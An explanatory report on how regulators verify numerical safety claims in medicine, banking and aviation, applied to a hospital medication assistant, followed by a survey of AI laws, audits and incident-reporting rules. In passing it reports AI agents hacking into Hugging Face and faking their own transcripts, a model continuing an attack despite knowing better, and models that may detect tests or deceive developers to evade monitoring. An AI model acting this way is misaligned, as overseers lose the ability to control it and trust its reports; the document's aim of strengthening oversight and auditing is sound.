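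## How regulators of medicine, banking and aviation check a threshold

Regulators of medical devices, banks and aircraft have checked numerical claims about complicated products for decades, but the evidence available to them differs. A device maker can usually test its product on patients before selling it, whereas a bank may not learn that a model was wrong until borrowers stop paying, and an aircraft maker can't run a test long enough to see the failures that matter most.

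### A diagnostic AI tested against preset limits

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a medical diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It examines retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision.

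The trial ran in ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. For each patient, the system reported that the patient had more than mild disease, that the patient did not, or that the pictures were too poor to use. Certified photographers then photographed the same patients' eyes with better equipment, and three expert readers graded those pictures by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the system's results.

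The plan set goals for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system catches, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The system had to meet both goals, because one that referred every patient to a specialist would have perfect sensitivity. The practices enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819.

| Measure | Goal | Limit in the formal test | Correct answers | Result | 95% interval |
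|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The results differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers adjusted them by a method fixed in advance.

The measured sensitivity of 87.2% was above the 85% goal, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial therefore showed convincingly that sensitivity was above 75%, the limit in the formal test, but not that it was above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would score above 85% about half the time. To show that sensitivity was above 85% with the same observed result, the researchers would have needed about 900 patients with the disease instead of 198. The same ambiguity could arise with the hospital's medication assistant. If it failed twice in 2,995 sessions, its maker could report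 a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, although the 95% upper bound would be about 2 in 1,000. A regulator has to say whether a threshold applies to the estimate or to the bound.

Fixing the measures beforehand mattered because the same trial produced several other figures for sensitivity: 97.4% for disease that threatened the patient's sight, 85.9% when the reference standard also included a scan of the retina's thickness, and 84.2% for swelling at the centre of the retina. A company free to choose its measure afterwards could have advertised 97.4%. The plan also fixed the system's cut-off for reporting disease. With a lower cut-off, the system catches more disease but refers more healthy people, so a company that could adjust it after seeing the results might turn a failed trial into a passing one.

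Partway through the study, the researchers recruited more people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The protocol had provided for this change, the statistician who triggered it hadn't seen any results, and the plan already contained a correction for its effect on specificity.

An outside firm locked the system before the first patient enrolled, carried out all maintenance, and stored the images and results where the maker, IDx, couldn't reach them. Another firm managed the data and audited the practices. IDx funded the trial, so neither firm was financially independent of the company, but IDx had little opportunity to alter the system or drop unfavourable results. The medication assistant's auditor could copy this arrangement at modest cost.

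The trial also shows why a plan has to cover missing results. Of the 892 people who completed all the procedures, 40 had no complete expert grading. Assuming the system was wrong about all 40 lowered its sensitivity to 80.7%, still above the tested limit. The system rejected the pictures of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would put sensitivity at about 83%, below the goal. That might be too harsh, since a doctor could send such patients to a specialist anyway, but someone has to decide beforehand whether "no answer" counts as a failure.

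An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute most of the ten-point drop to the trial's more demanding reference pictures, its inexperienced photographers and its less selected patients. A buyer who had only the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but in the trial it missed about 13%.

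The FDA seems to have accepted that many misses partly because existing care was no better. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught an average of 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The hospital has no such comparison for its medication assistant. If doctors and nurses mishandle 5 in 1,000 comparable sessions, an assistant that mishandles 2 in 1,000 would be an improvement even though it fails the advertised limit. The limit would still help check the maker's honesty, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the product would also want the error rate for doctors and nurses.

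### Planned changes and generative AI devices

The trial's result applied to the locked system. The maker paid for a new study at eight practices to test a later version, which used a cheaper handheld camera and took one picture per eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this study as preregistered, but enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and registration followed on 29 March. There may be an innocent reason for the gap, but an auditor should always compare those two dates.

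Requiring a new study and application for every change would discourage makers from improving their products. The FDA therefore lets a maker of an AI device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

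A plan for the medication assistant might cover monthly updates to the drug database. In it, the maker would state how many sessions involving the changed drugs it will run, how many failures would block the update, and how to restore the old version. The maker would also consider what could go wrong, such as the assistant confusing a new drug with an older one that has a similar name. Letting the assistant place orders instead of only drafting them would be a different kind of change, for which the maker should expect to apply again.

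These plans work for changes the maker can foresee and control. A product built on another company's language model can also change when that company updates the model. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't change policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years.

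The discussion paper would rate risk on two scales. One runs from software that only provides information to software that acts on its own, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the evidence required would depend on where a product falls on these scales, whether or not it contains a language model. An assistant that places orders for blood thinners would be near the top of both. But the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each position would require, as Covington points out, so the maker can't yet look up how many sessions to test. The discussion paper also doesn't settle which products count as medical devices.

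The FDA doubts that its usual approach of testing a representative sample will work for generative AI, because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggests a "competency assessment" instead, loosely inspired by how doctors train and qualify. Its announcement describes benchmark tests without patients, followed by clinical confirmation that the device performs as intended.

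The comparison with doctors is imperfect because language models' abilities go together less predictably than doctors' do. Examiners can test a doctor on a few topics because someone who passes a pharmacology exam can almost certainly also follow a nurse's instruction to hold a drug. In the replays described earlier, however, Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued its attack despite having the right answer. The clinical confirmation would therefore have to test obedience and honest reporting directly.

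The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. It is already trying a version of this trade in TEMPO, a pilot scheme for digital devices used in chronic disease. Participating manufacturers may ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data from real use. The trade makes sense only if monitoring can detect the relevant failures, so before agreeing to it the FDA should ask what share of those failures the monitoring has been measured to catch.

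The FDA suggests that when a product is built on another company's model, the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. The device maker could then refer to that file in its own application, with the developer's permission. The agency would see more than the device maker can, which resembles the access an auditor wants. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

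### How banks validate their models

Banks use models to estimate how many borrowers will default or how much a trading desk might lose, among other things. In 2011, US regulators published guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

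The regulators expect a bank to validate its own models, normally before first use. Validators examine each model's design, including its assumptions and the data behind it. They compare its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis). They also monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Outcomes analysis is the closest thing in banking to checking a failure rate. Suppose a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. If the model is correct, the bank should see two or three such losses in a year of 250 trading days. Ten would be strong evidence against the model, since ten or more would occur only about 0.03% of the time if it were correct. But if the true share is 2%, the bank should expect only five such losses, and five or more would occur about 11% of the time even if the model were correct.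 A year's results therefore can't reliably distinguish a correct model from one that is wrong by a factor of two.

Banks have an advantage over the hospital here because their routine records capture the outcomes. A trading loss appears in the accounts and a missed loan payment appears in the borrower's file, whatever the model predicted. The medication assistant's omissions go unrecorded unless someone notices them.

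The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They must know enough to find the faults, be independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank for managers to act on their findings. Most of the outside reviews of AI described earlier lacked that standing. METR could show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, but it had no power to delay a release. In the hospital, the challenger might be a chief pharmacist with authority to stop the assistant from placing orders.

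The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The older text said that people with no stake in whether a model passed should generally validate it, and that banks should review each model at least once a year. The new text leaves the timing to the bank and says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. Rigour does matter, but outsiders can check independence much more easily. The new text also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revisions as promoting flexibility.

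A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional formula that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that reads the same applications and writes a recommendation. The bank has to decide for itself what controls the agent needs. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July, mentions that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems. Until the regulators go further, a bank can say that it follows the guidance without having validated its generative AI and AI agents, which are its most unpredictable software.

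Banks could still apply the same principles voluntarily, including those for models bought from a vendor. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank remains responsible for understanding the model, monitoring it and comparing its results with real outcomes. The guidance also allows a bank that urgently needs a model to use it before validation is complete, if the bank tells the people concerned and considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This is much the same as the approach suggested earlier for urgent repairs to the hospital's assistant.

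### Aircraft and failure rates nobody can test

For failures that could destroy an airliner, aviation regulators usually express the limit as about one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test could confirm such a rate for software. Regulators therefore look at how the manufacturer designed and built the system.

Engineers first work out what each failure would do to the aircraft, then design it so that no single failure is catastrophic, for example by adding independent backups. They can measure and combine the failure rates of hardware parts. Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so the usual standard, DO-178C, sets stricter development rules for software whose failure would be more serious. Meeting the standard doesn't establish a numerical failure rate for the software.

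Under the strictest rules, the manufacturer has to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For many steps, someone other than the author has to do the checking. The tests also have to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome. Suppose the software may reverse the engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions met, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the throttle at idle.

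These methods transfer poorly to a language model. No line of code in the medication assistant corresponds to "hold a drug when a nurse says so", because that behaviour comes from billions of learned weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because a single session runs nearly all the code that multiplies those weights. The measure would be close to 100% after one test and would barely help predict the assistant's behaviour in the next session.

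The aviation approach works better for the parts around the model. A rule in the ordering system that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum is ordinary software, which engineers can trace, test and sometimes prove correct. An extreme overdose would then reach a patient only if both the assistant and the rule failed. The rule would not prevent a missed dose or a false account, so it supports a claim about overdoses but not the maker's full claim.

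Evidence about process is also indirect. People trust it in aviation partly because aircraft have been in service for decades, and language models that place drug orders have no comparable record.

### Safety cases and the danger of paperwork

When no single test can settle whether a system is safe, a safety case combines different kinds of evidence into a written argument. A British defence standard quoted by the UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Britain has also used safety cases for nuclear sites, railways and offshore oil.

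For the medication assistant, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for general wards. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence. The audit is evidence that the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, and a comparison with last year's records is evidence that the audited sessions resemble those on the wards. The hash indicates that the installed build is the audited one, and a study on those wards suggests that pharmacists catch most of the dangerous orders that remain. Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge each step, and the case fails if an essential step has no support.

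The offshore industry turned to safety cases after detailed rules failed to prevent the 1988 fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a fire protection rule that backfired. It required sprays to cover the whole production deck, but the pumps could lift only a limited amount of sea water, so the operator fitted fine nozzles. Inspectors had nozzles cleared when corrosion blocked them, but others were blocked by the next inspection. Only a few areas really needed drenching, and an operator who had started by considering the danger instead of the rule could have protected those areas properly.

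But writing a safety argument doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about the danger. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe, a risk that dated back to the aircraft's design. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case that declared the aircraft safe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

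The judge returned to the subject in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers. The aircraft's manufacturer had written the safety case for a fee of several hundred thousand pounds. Very few of the people who flew and repaired the Nimrods at their home base knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks it listed, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper remedy.

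The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A good record is evidence only while conditions stay similar, but the Nimrods had aged and the air force was flying them harder during a period of cuts and reorganisation. Similarly, a year without apparent problems on general wards would be little evidence that a medication assistant is safe in intensive care.

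Haddon-Cave listed twelve common faults of military safety cases, several of which would be easy to repeat in AI. Authors tried to show that the system was safe instead of looking for ways it could be unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the company had followed the procedure for writing the case, but not whether the argument was right. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard the same complaint, that auditors "chase paper trails" and don't check what is happening on the ground. For the hospital, checking on the ground would mean going to a ward, picking some recent orders and finding out what the nurses had asked for.

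He still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the ministry to keep them as short documents called "Risk Cases", which the ministry and the armed forces would write instead of the manufacturer, with help from front-line staff. Haddon-Cave has said that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. By the same logic, the hospital should write the case for its medication assistant, with help from nurses and pharmacists. The hospital would need test results and technical details from the maker, but its own staff know which orders tend to conflict and which alerts everyone ignores.

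Companies that write safety arguments about their own AI models are in the opposite position. Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, and the miscounted survey shows how a bad argument can go unnoticed when its conclusion is correct. There is little evidence on how well safety cases work in general. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the method, sets out research to establish whether they meet their intended needs, under what circumstances, and at what cost.

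### Where alignment claims fit badly

The table compares what each sector demands with what a regulator could ask of the medication assistant.

| | Diagnostic device | Bank model | Aircraft software | Medication assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | A stated purpose, with more analysis for new uses | Stated functions on a stated aircraft | Listed wards and tasks |
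| Preset criteria | Limits for sensitivity and specificity | Limits chosen by the bank | Development rules that depend on the severity of a failure | Fewer than 1 failure of each kind in 1,000 sessions, at 95% confidence |
| Independent data | New patients, graded by people who can't see the system's answers | Data not used to build the model, then real outcomes | Separate checks of requirements, code and tests | New sessions chosen by the auditor |
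| Change control | An authorised plan or a new application | Monitoring and fresh validation where needed | Approval of design changes | A new test after any listed change |
| Duty to report | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | None in the guidance | Certain failures and defects | Set by contract, unless the law treats it as a device |

Most of the last column is achievable, but three features of the assistant make it harder to check than the products in the other columns.

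One difficulty is open-ended use. IDx-DR takes four photographs and gives one of three answers, whereas a nurse can type anything into the medication assistant, which can respond with any sequence of orders. Restricting the assistant to listed tasks would narrow the range, though staff could still describe each task in countless ways. A regulator can sample from past sessions, as the hospital did for its claim, but the result is weak evidence of how the assistant handles requests unlike those in the records.

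Another difficulty is the lack of an agreed right answer. The eye trial had a long-established grading scale and trained readers, but its result still depended on the reference standard. Scans found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, only six of whom the readers had identified from photographs. Adding the scans to the reference standard changed the system's overall sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points, which was tolerable with a goal of 85%. The same change in the medication assistant's failure rate would be 13 times the hospital's limit.

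Pharmacists may also disagree about whether the assistant followed a vague instruction. If two of them disagree about 1% of sessions, about 30 of the 2,995 test sessions will be in dispute, and under a zero-failure plan the assistant fails the test if even one of those is ruled a failure. The result then depends almost entirely on how the auditor settles disputes. Three pharmacists could vote on each disputed session, as the eye trial's readers did, using written definitions agreed before the test. If many sessions are still in dispute under those definitions, the claim is too vague to test against a limit of 1 in 1,000.

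The third difficulty is that the assistant may react to being tested. In the eye trial, the researchers hid the system's answers from the people grading the pictures. They did not need to hide the trial from the system, because a program that only reads photographs of retinas cannot recognise a trial. The assistant might recognise one, because the text of a hospital session can contain many clues that it is artificial.

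Outcomes analysis avoids this problem because it uses real sessions, but by then patients have already been exposed to any failure. The hospital could reduce that risk by having a pharmacist check each of the first 2,995 sessions before any order takes effect. The pharmacist would have to check the orders outside the assistant, after it had placed them, so that its prompt, tools and permissions were the same as in later use. This would take the pharmacist no more time than a test with scripted sessions, and the sessions would come from the hospital's own wards.

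## What laws and pledges now require developers to report

Regulators of medicine, banking and aviation check individual products in specific uses. Lawmakers have also begun to regulate AI itself, and several US states focus on the companies that train the largest models. These states mostly require a developer to publish a "framework", its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. No law or pledge described here sets a numerical limit on how often a model may act against its instructions.

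| Instrument | What the developer must state | Who checks | Access | What the public sees | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system meets the act's requirements | The company itself for most uses, an outside body for many medical devices | Documentation, and more if the outside body needs it | A database entry for many uses | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
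| EU AI Act, most capable general models | It has evaluated the model and reduced serious risks | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Documents, and the model itself on demand | Mostly summaries | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Its framework and the results of its risk assessments | No routine outside check | None guaranteed | The framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million |
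| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | A new state office | Mainly the developer's reports | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Also a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | It has controls that monitor capabilities and alignment | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Up to the company | No duty to publish | None |
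| Federal review before release | Nothing published | A group led by the National Security Agency | The model, for up to 30 days | Nothing required | None published |

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A company that sells such a system must keep technical documentation and complete a "conformity assessment" showing that the system meets the act's requirements. For most uses outside regulated products, the company does the assessment itself. If a medical device already needs approval from an outside certification body, that body also checks the AI requirements. The medication assistant would probably be in this group, because it acts on patients' treatment.

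Two of the duties come close to requiring a threshold claim. The company must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, and it must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The maker's limit of 1 in 1,000 could be one of those thresholds. But the company chooses the thresholds, and the act doesn't specify a confidence level or how many sessions to test.

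Other duties are vaguer. Human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the act doesn't specify how accurate an explanation must be or how anyone should check it. A company could offer a picture that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on, even if the picture reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

As passed, the act applied the high-risk rules to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier that says it complies should therefore say which requirements it means and when they start to apply to its product.

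The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access they need. No US state law described here gives a regulator such a clear power to test a model.

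A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it promise to use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, given the shortage of experts described earlier.

### California and New York

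California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois later adopted the same thresholds, according to a comparison of the three laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

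All three laws also define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A medication assistant that harmed many patients over a year, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

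California requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each major new model. The state bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, whereas the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3%.

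New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to file reports, according to Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*.

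The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can issue rules and enforce the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the act's sponsor. It had no full-time employees until September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

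In November 2026, New York's governor also announced that a state centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, would independently test the most advanced systems, including checking whether they behave as intended (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The centre has $25 million from the state and a $30 million gift, according to the State University of New York (SUNY, 2026). It will have more than 80 researchers and use the state's Empire AI computers (Telecompaper, *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*).

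With that staff and computing power, the centre could run thousands of sessions on a released model and publish the failure rate. But a duty to file reports doesn't oblige a developer to hand over its model's weights, so the centre may have only the access any paying customer has. It could then test claims about the public version of a model but not examine the version the developer uses internally.

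### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That verification covers the developer's compliance with the law, but not necessarily its claims about a model.

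Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor reports whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model 500 times for attempts to evade control, and to delay the release if more than two succeed. The auditor can check that the developer ran all 500 tests, counted the successes correctly and followed its rule. But a model that succeeded twice could have a true success rate as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence, and the act doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether that rate is safe enough.

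The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is in the same section, so an audit of compliance with that section should arguably cover it too. The auditor would then need to examine the evidence for a statement such as "the risk is very low". Illinois also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, an exception that might cover an honest miscount like the one METR found in Anthropic's survey.

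The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. This improves on the voluntary reviews described earlier, in which the company decided what to share. But "materials" could mean only documents and test logs, or could also include the model's weights and activations. The auditor's best argument for access to these would be that the developer committed in its framework to tests that nobody can check without them.

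The developer may restrict how the auditor takes notes, copies documents or removes them from the building. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could conflict with the act's requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which call for the auditor to keep a full record of the evidence. If the auditor can't keep copies, the developer would need to preserve the evidence in a form that a later reviewer could inspect and the developer couldn't alter.

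The act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two developers could therefore publish audit reports with similar conclusions based on very different amounts of work, though each report must describe the audit methods and the information reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if they ask for more, the act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, though regulators might obtain the full report in an investigation. The developer must describe and justify its redactions where it safely can. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

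### Who may work as an AI auditor

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to have no financial ties with the developer beyond their fee, but it doesn't license them. California and Virginia have focused first on the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, describes three measures that the two states enacted that year.

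Under California's SB 813, a state agency brings together working groups to set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its experts testified in favour of the California bills.

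None of these measures requires a developer to buy an audit, so California will have rules about auditors without requiring audits of the largest developers. Illinois will require audits but won't have a register of auditors. Its developers might prefer auditors from California's register, since registration would be some evidence of competence. But a register can't show which auditors file accurate reports, which only repeat measurements revealed in Gujarat.

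SB 813 could do more for threshold claims if its working groups agree on how an auditor should count failures, handle missing sessions or report an upper confidence bound. Without such standards, two registered auditors could test the same claim by different methods and reach opposite conclusions.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control at each company (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of this.

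Unlike the Illinois law, the accord mentions alignment by name. It also asks companies to make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a response to incidents like those described earlier. But it creates no legal duties or penalties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December, the administration and the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

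| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

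The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could therefore accept the job without knowing what the controls have to achieve. There is no deadline for finishing the first audit, as Stan notes, so a company could meet every date in the table without ever receiving an audit report.

The auditor's role is also unclear. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous work that the company's own staff could do, and an auditor who helped run it would later have to judge their own work.

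The audits could still produce useful numbers, such as the share of planted failures that a company's monitor catches. But under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and neither the four layers nor the December deadlines require publication. A company that falsely advertised its compliance could still face action under the ordinary rules on deceptive advertising, which the FTC used against Workado.

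### A federal review with a secret threshold

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency designs the process. In an August opinion article, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says that the benchmarking process is classified and that the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret. De Mooy thinks developers probably take part because resisting would hurt them more than complying.

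The threshold that decides which models the review covers is also secret, so a developer can't work out during training whether its model will be covered. De Mooy accepts that some tests must stay secret but argues that the government could publish the threshold. US export rules have long worked this way. For example, they have stated the encryption key length that brings a product under control, while the government's methods of assessing products remained classified.

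De Mooy suggests the government could encourage participation by letting companies announce that a model has completed the review. A hospital should give such an announcement little weight, because it couldn't find out what the reviewers had tested, what counted as a pass, or whether they had looked at anything like ward work. The reviewers may have had better access than any private auditor, but a secret result gives people outside the government very little assurance.

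### Which incidents developers must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's code of practice, developers have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In Illinois, an incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a model escaped control or because somebody stole or altered its weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

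OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and faked some of their own transcripts, apparently without injuring anyone. Under the Illinois law, only the rule on deception could cover such a case. That rule excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed the exercise to test hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. The exclusion is narrower than the one in the federal bill described earlier, which would exclude structured testing in general. The developer would still have to decide whether its agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and would file no report if it decided that it didn't.

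The hospital's case is just as uncertain, because the act doesn't define "loss of control". If the assistant cancelled a drug against a nurse's instruction and the patient died, that might count. The duty to report would fall on the developer of the underlying model, not the hospital, and only if the model was large enough. The hospital's contract with the assistant's maker should therefore require both of them to tell that developer about serious failures.

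Even with complete reports, nobody could calculate a failure rate, because developers don't have to report how many sessions their models handled. Illinois also exempts the reports from its freedom of information law. From 2029, the state will publish an anonymized summary of them each year. Researchers could use it to see what kinds of incidents occur, but probably not to compare developers.

### Do the laws ask for more than anyone can check?

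Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure the gap between what governments ask for and what outsiders can verify. They coded 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary standards, a vetoed bill and companies' own safety policies. For each, they estimated how much access its accepted evidence requires and compared that with the access outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if evaluators already had enough access, amber if a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access wasn't in wide use.

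Sixteen instruments were rated amber and three red. One, a UN resolution, had no rating. The only one rated partly green was Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire about how a company manages its AI. It tests specific properties that an outsider can measure again, such as bias on a stated metric. The claim about the medication assistant is more like a claim about one of these properties than a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

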